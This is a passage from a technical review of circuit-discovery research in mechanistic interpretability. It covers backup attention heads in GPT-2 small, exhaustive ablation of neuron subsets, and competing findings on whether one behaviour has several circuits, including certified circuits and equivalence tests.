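In the intact model $q$ is 1, so the output is 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is 0. An unconnected component with the same activation would give the same two results. Once the primary set is removed, the output equals $b$, so only the backup affects it.

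The proof covers only scores that examine one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out detecting real backups in an intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output followed that of the name movers across prompts. This measure, co-activation, requires no ablation and found the backups in GPT-2 small almost as well as CoAx did.

#### Results and controls

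The table gives ROC-AUC scores for picking out the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching with gradient dropping, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the normal effect | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |
| CoAx, candidates limited to layers 9 to 11 | 0.909 |
| CoAx, with the model's rescaling factors frozen | 0.983 |
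| Gradient dropping, score after removal minus score before | 0.938 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | 0.93 |
| CoAx, after removing three other heads with a similar overall effect | 0.40 |

The last row is the most convincing control. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the model. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the model is disrupted. The frozen-rescaling row also rules out the possibility that the scores only reflect the residual stream shrinking after an ablation.

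Comparing the model before and after the removal seems to matter more than the details of the score, because gradient dropping does nearly as well when used in the same way. The 0.941 figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because there are so few backups to find. CoAx's top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and its top 20 include six.

To check that the top eight heads compensate, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then held those eight at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random sets. Adding the eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups also cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly better than the documented circuit's 0.30. But ranking heads only by their effect after the ablation gave an even lower score of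 0.18 with just one documented backup on the list, so a low incompleteness score is poor evidence that a method has found the right heads.

#### Other models and the need for a primary set

No other model has a documented list of backups. Gong and colleagues therefore tested eight more models, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated random sequence. They removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads selected by each method, and compared the damage with the damage from ten random heads. The heads CoAx selected caused more damage than random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much when averaged over model families. Attribution patching with gradient dropping averaged 6.9 times as much without any conditioning.

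The similar scores are unsurprising because the test measured total damage, and a head that was important all along adds as much to that total as a backup does. The experiment shows that CoAx finds important heads in other models, but not that it finds backups there. In a more direct test on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to recovery after they removed one of four groups. CoAx scores were positively correlated with these contributions in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

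CoAx also needs a primary set chosen in advance. An incomplete set lowers the score only slightly, to 0.94 with one of the three name movers and 0.97 with two. Adding four heads that don't belong does more damage, lowering it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem. It is the harder problem for the duplicates and backup networks, because every part scores 0 when ablated alone, which leaves a researcher with nothing to start from. Name movers are easier to identify because they visibly copy names to the output, regardless of what ablating them does.

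### Do the backup name movers respond?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that wake up when the name movers fail, but their measurements suggest a more gradual change. The researchers scaled the name movers' outputs down from full strength to zero in four equal steps and measured the extra loss from ablating a backup head at each strength. The average was 0.047 at full strength, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Ablating a backup head therefore already increased the loss when the name movers were at full strength, and the effect grew by almost the same amount at each step.

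This agrees with the dose law of Ahmad and colleagues, in which later components respond in proportion to the signal they receive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT grew roughly linearly as they moved a head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one. Together, these three studies, which used different methods, make a sudden switch unlikely for these heads as a group. But Gong and colleagues averaged over heads and prompts, which could hide sudden switches in individual heads or on individual prompts. Averaging could also hide such switches in the evidence for the dose law.

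Vaidyanathan and colleagues disagree with the usual account of which heads respond. If a backup takes over from the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are gone. Yet the effect changed by at most 0.02 for three of the four backups that resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10). Head 9.0 comes too early in the model to respond, but the other two could have. The effect changed most for heads that don't resemble name movers. It went from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2, which copies both names, and from −0.36 to +0.24 for head 11.2, which normally favours "John".

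The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the eight backups sum to about 1.06, and Gong and colleagues found that the group's direct effect rose by 1.11. The studies measure different kinds of effect, so the close match may be partly luck, but both show a sizeable response from the group. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about four-fifths of the 1.06, which can't be seen from a group total. The studies also roughly agree on head 10.6, with increases of 0.10 and 0.14.

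Two differences in method might explain the rest. One is the value used to replace the name movers' outputs. Gong and colleagues used zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from a prompt with other names, which may preserve a signal that the head has copied a name. Such a signal might also explain the weak responses that Ahmad and colleagues found in heads such as 10.1. However, the CoAx ranking hardly changed when Gong and colleagues used average or randomly chosen activations instead of zeros, so the replacement value is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

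The studies also differ in what they measured. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the logit difference between the two names. The CoAx score covers the full vocabulary, and for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the effect lay along the direction that separates the two names. A head can therefore score high even if its influence on "Mary" against "John" barely changes. This difference seems the more likely explanation, and it counts against using the score alone to decide that a head backs up this behaviour. Reporting both measures for each head after the same ablation would settle the question.

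### Every subset of twelve neurons

If a group is small enough, a researcher can test every subset instead of choosing between pairs, samples and a known primary set. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of 12 MLP neurons, which have 4,096 subsets each. The paper is a single-author preprint on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

The study was a response to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing different neurons could also cause it.

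He wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. He tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the 10 or 11 questions that each could answer. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

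A few neurons were usually enough to change the model's preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In Qwen, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on 3 of the 10 questions where the full group did. The same was true of 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

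Each of these subsets is enough to stop the model from preferring "Scar". The conjunctive parts in the toy networks behave the same way, since ablating either one turns Y off, whereas the duplicates must both be ablated. The subsets are therefore not necessarily redundant in the way the duplicates are. But they do look like duplicates if we ask what makes the model say "Simba", because either subset is enough.

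Another, simpler explanation is that the neurons' effects are nearly additive. The sum of the single effects explains 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1, and the preference starts at 3.5. Any four neurons will then reverse the preference, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each reverse it. The neurons would be redundant only in that there are more of them than the change requires.

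This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the correct answer's logit had a smaller lead. They occurred in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

#### A group that fails one control

In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options and selected the 12 neurons whose zero ablation did the most damage. Ablating all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 neurons were almost perfectly additive, and they carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. By these tests, the group looks like a mechanism for recalling capitals.

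Replacing the same activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.5, and they typically differed from their average on other questions by about 0.12. Zero ablation removed a steady signal that the model relies on, but there is no evidence that the signal was related to Paris or Stockholm. It resembles the connection carrying token positions that Miller and colleagues found, which matters under zero ablation but has no visible effect under resampling.

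Testing every subset could not expose this because all 4,096 tests used the same replacement value. The additive result made the group look unusually well understood. Yavuz recommends that anyone reporting the effect of a group of neurons also try replacement activations from comparable prompts and test a random set of neurons.

The exhaustive search can also miss redundant neurons. Each group of 12 contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects on their own and the six with the next-largest effects according to a gradient estimate. Two exact duplicates would score 0 on both measures, so neither would be among the 12 whose subsets Yavuz tested.

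## Several circuits for one behaviour

Yavuz found groups of neurons with no members in common that could each change a model's answer. Researchers sometimes describe results like this by saying that a behaviour has several circuits, which can mean three different things:

- Two working routes: the network contains two sets of components that can each produce the output.
- An unstable search: a discovery method returns different circuits when someone reruns it with other prompts or another random seed.
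- Undecided evidence: two explanations fit every observation so far, so nobody can choose between them.

All three are true of the duplicates network. A and B are two working routes to Y, and ACDC returns one or the other depending on which it tests first. A researcher who only ablates parts also can't distinguish the duplicates network from the backup network, though freezing B distinguishes them.

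A network can have two routes to a behaviour even if every run finds the same circuit, because edge attribution patching (EAP) drops both duplicates every time. A component whose effect is close to the threshold may also appear in some runs and not in others, even if no other component can do its job.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

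They searched in two ways. In one, they started from circuits. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what remained as a separate network, and kept the subnetworks with perfect accuracy. They then tried to label each remaining neuron with a logic gate that matched its activations. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two binary inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an "or" gate if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and an "and" gate if we count only 2 as true.

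The other search started from algorithms, such as "one input or the other, and not both", and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. To test a match, the researchers set an intermediate result in the algorithm to its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed.

| Question | Answers that passed the test perfectly |
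|---|---|
| Which subnetwork computes XOR? | 85 |
| Which gates does a given subnetwork contain? | 535.8 on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Both of the two tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

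These counts probably overstate the problem. The search treats every subnetwork as a separate circuit, so many of the 85 may differ by only a connection or two. By the same test, the duplicates network has three perfect circuits (A, B, and both together), although we know exactly how it works. The test runs a subnetwork by itself and doesn't measure what the deleted parts were doing in the full network.

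The gate labels are harder to dismiss, because two researchers could agree on every activation and still disagree about what a neuron computes. But for the neuron that adds its inputs, they would disagree because both labels reduce three values to two. It would be better to describe that neuron as computing a sum.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit would not single out one explanation. They suggest either accepting several explanations if each is useful for prediction and control, or requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. The second option would rule out a circuit with only A in the duplicates network, since B is active and sufficient for Y.

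### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched it repeatedly and penalised each search for reusing edges that an earlier one had selected. They looked mainly for what they call sheaves, sets of edges that perform a task when every other edge carries zero. Their search learns a mask over the edges, rewarding accuracy, a small number of edges, and poor performance by the edges left out. The added penalty is proportional to

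$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ the set already selected, and $\sigma(l_e)$ a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the new search leans towards keeping edge $e$.

For the Mary-and-John task, Chen, Jin and colleagues found two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the graph. Both always gave the correct name the higher probability, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many, though the researchers describe the overlap as close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. Across 20 runs on the Mary-and-John task, only 11 edges appeared in every sheaf.

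They conclude that several routes are active in the normal run, unlike backups that respond only to damage, but their results give reasons to doubt this. Removing either sheaf from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, although more than 90% of the other sheaf's edges remained. If the two sheaves were independent routes, removing one should leave the other working, as it does in the duplicates network. The 11 edges common to all 20 sheaves reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, which strongly suggests a common core.

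Three of those edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They connect the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, that layer to head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. Surprisingly, this head helps even though in the full model it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. The sheaf keeps no edges into the part of the head that decides where to attend, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would then suppress "John" more than "Mary". If so, the sheaf gets the right answer in a way that the full model doesn't.

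Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If the edges worked only as a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing two, so they must also affect the output in other ways. The pattern is closer to that of the duplicates network, where Y survives one loss but not two.

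The search found no sheaf with accuracy above 80% when they barred it from using any of the three edges. It succeeded once they split the sentences by name order ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). They take this to mean that the core is needed only for the combined task. But if the order never changes, a circuit can copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name occurs twice, so success on each half is weak evidence that a model can do without the core.

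How much circuits can differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. With EdgePruning, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### The argument that several circuits must exist

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that sparse circuits with little overlap should be common in large models:

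1. Give each edge a list of numbers that says how much it changes each measured output, such as the logits for "Mary" and "John" on each test prompt.
2. Assume that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.
3. Divide the space of possible sums into small cells of width $\delta$. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall in the same cell, so their effects differ by at most $\delta$ on every output.
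4. If the average cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any given one, some cell contains two circuits with little overlap.
5. Suppose the full model's top answer always leads by at least $\gamma$. Any circuit whose logits are all within $\gamma/2$ of the model's will give the same answer, so small differences between circuits don't show up in accuracy.

In step 3, two circuits with $s$ edges each must share a cell if

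$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $E$ is the number of edges in the graph, $B$ is the largest effect of a single edge, and $D$ is the number of measured outputs. The left side grows very quickly with the size of the model, but the right side grows just as quickly with the number of outputs. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. With 100 cells per output, the guarantee covers only 22 outputs, such as the logit difference on 22 prompts. The graph used in the experiments has about 32,500 edges and would cover several hundred outputs.

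Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could be wrong. The proof assumes, but doesn't show, that they are close to the full model.

Step 2 assumes local linearity, which means that each edge contributes about the same amount whichever other edges are present. Of the four toy networks, only the additive one satisfies it. This is a strong assumption for a sheaf that keeps 4% of the edges, since removing the other 96% is a large change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the Mary-and-John circuit interacts strongly with the other heads of GPT-2 small. The argument makes it plausible that a behaviour built from many small additive contributions has several circuits, but GPT-2 small doesn't seem to perform this task that way.

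### Different edges, same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret differences between circuits in the opposite way, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They studied a copying task in which a model reads five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and must then predict the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

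In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new sentences, and very little from how common the words were.

They tested whether the circuits do the same thing in several ways:

- They ran each circuit on new sentences from the same band. Accuracy was 99% to 102% of its value on the circuit's own sentences, even where as few as 21% of the edges had recurred in all three runs.
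- They took the edges found in only one band and added them to the edges found in every condition. The improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band where ACDC had found them.
- They kept only edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In all but the smallest model, this closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges found everywhere and the full circuit.
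- They replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a sentence in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted sentence at least 94% of the time.

To check that these tests can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised pairing after another. Ablations showed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit comparisons detected differences in both edges and function.

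Running a circuit on other sentences tests only its answers, and two different copying algorithms could both pass. Replacing the residual stream comes closer to comparing the computations, but the stream may already contain the answer, regardless of which route wrote it. Consistent with this, swaps in the first three layers never made the output follow the inserted sentence. The shared edges are better evidence for a single mechanism because they involve most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying.

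In the largest model, however, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. Circuits extracted from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised overlap, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC as usual, and both found shared edges that account for much of the performance. Two circuits can also look different when compared by edges but nearly identical when compared by heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the pairs of sheaves overlapped much more in their components than in their edges. In the Pythia models, keeping every outgoing edge of the core's components, instead of just the selected edges, raised accuracy by 22 to 85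 percentage points.

### Equivalence without an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, assuming this leaves the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 1 if both outcomes are equally common and 0 if the variant is always more similar.

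They tried this on transformers they had built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers, and two counted them. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

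A researcher could treat two sheaves from one model as two models and compare them in this way. But the method requires knowing which components don't matter, and if a model has two circuits for the same behaviour, altering everything outside one of them may disable the other.

### Certificates of stability

If the problem is an unstable search, one solution is to keep only the components it finds reliably. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a discovery method 1,000 times, leaving out each prompt with probability $p$ in each run. A component is "in" if more than a share $\tau$ of runs include it (after allowing for sampling error), "out" if the runs exclude it equally consistently, and undecided otherwise. The certified circuit contains only the "in" components.

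They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these in and out decisions would be the same for any set of prompts that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, their usual settings for image models, the guarantee covers one change ($r = 1$). Covering five changes at the same $\tau$ would require leaving out about 89% of the examples in each run. Hadad and colleagues' guarantees, by contrast, apply to a fixed circuit whose inputs change.

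On the Mary-and-John task, the certified circuit contained 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. Both were 100% accurate. In an image classifier, certified circuits were about half the size of ordinary ones and more accurate (95% versus 83%).

A certificate can still be misleading about redundant parts. Suppose a search of the duplicates network returns A in half the runs and B in the other half. Both are then undecided, and the certified circuit contains neither, so it can't produce Y. If the search returns A in 98% of runs and B in the rest, A is certified as in and B as out. This guarantees only that the search will keep leaving B out, and B may still have a role in the network. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model. The undecided components may be worth examining, since they will often include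 parts that can replace each other.

### Which circuit is the mechanism?

A researcher who finds several circuits for a behaviour could define the mechanism as all of them together, the function they share, or the circuit that acted on the input in question. These definitions lead to different predictions about ablation.

| Answer | Duplicates | Backup | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the circuits | A and B | A and B | Y survives the loss of either part, but not of both |
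| Shared function | Passing the signal to Y | Passing the signal to Y | Y survives as long as some working route remains |
| Route that acted on this input | A and B | A | Y stops if we ablate the route and hold idle parts at their recorded values |

The union, which is close to what minimal sufficient sets give, suits someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because it includes everything that could still produce that behaviour. In practice, the union may have no natural limit. The 20 Mary-and-John sheaves averaged less than 3% of the graph each but together covered about 23%, and further runs would probably add more. The model also stopped working after losing one sheaf, which suggests that the sheaves were not true alternatives.

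The shared function explains why circuits with different edges work on one another's prompts, which Bayat Makou and colleagues compare to degeneracy in biology. But we can't use it to predict whether ablating a particular component, such as head 10.7, will hurt performance. The explanation also depends on how much detail the function includes. All 85 subnetworks that Méloux and colleagues found compute XOR, even though the gates assigned to them are often incompatible. To describe a mechanism, the function has to include the intermediate steps, which are harder to compare than final answers.

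The route that acted on an input gives the most specific prediction and is the only one of the three answers that separates the duplicates from the backup, but it can change from prompt to prompt. Franco and colleagues (2026), as described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each Mary-and-John prompt and found that the circuits fell into families according to the sentence template. A single name mover could carry different signals in different templates. We also can't predict from the route what will happen after an ordinary ablation, because a backup may take over.

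The route the model used still seems the best choice for explaining why it gave a particular answer, because this excludes circuits that work only in isolation. The three-edge sheaf gets most Mary-and-John sentences right when everything else is set to zero, but head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in a normal run. Recording what the head writes on an ordinary prompt is enough to show that the model doesn't arrive at "Mary" through the sheaf.
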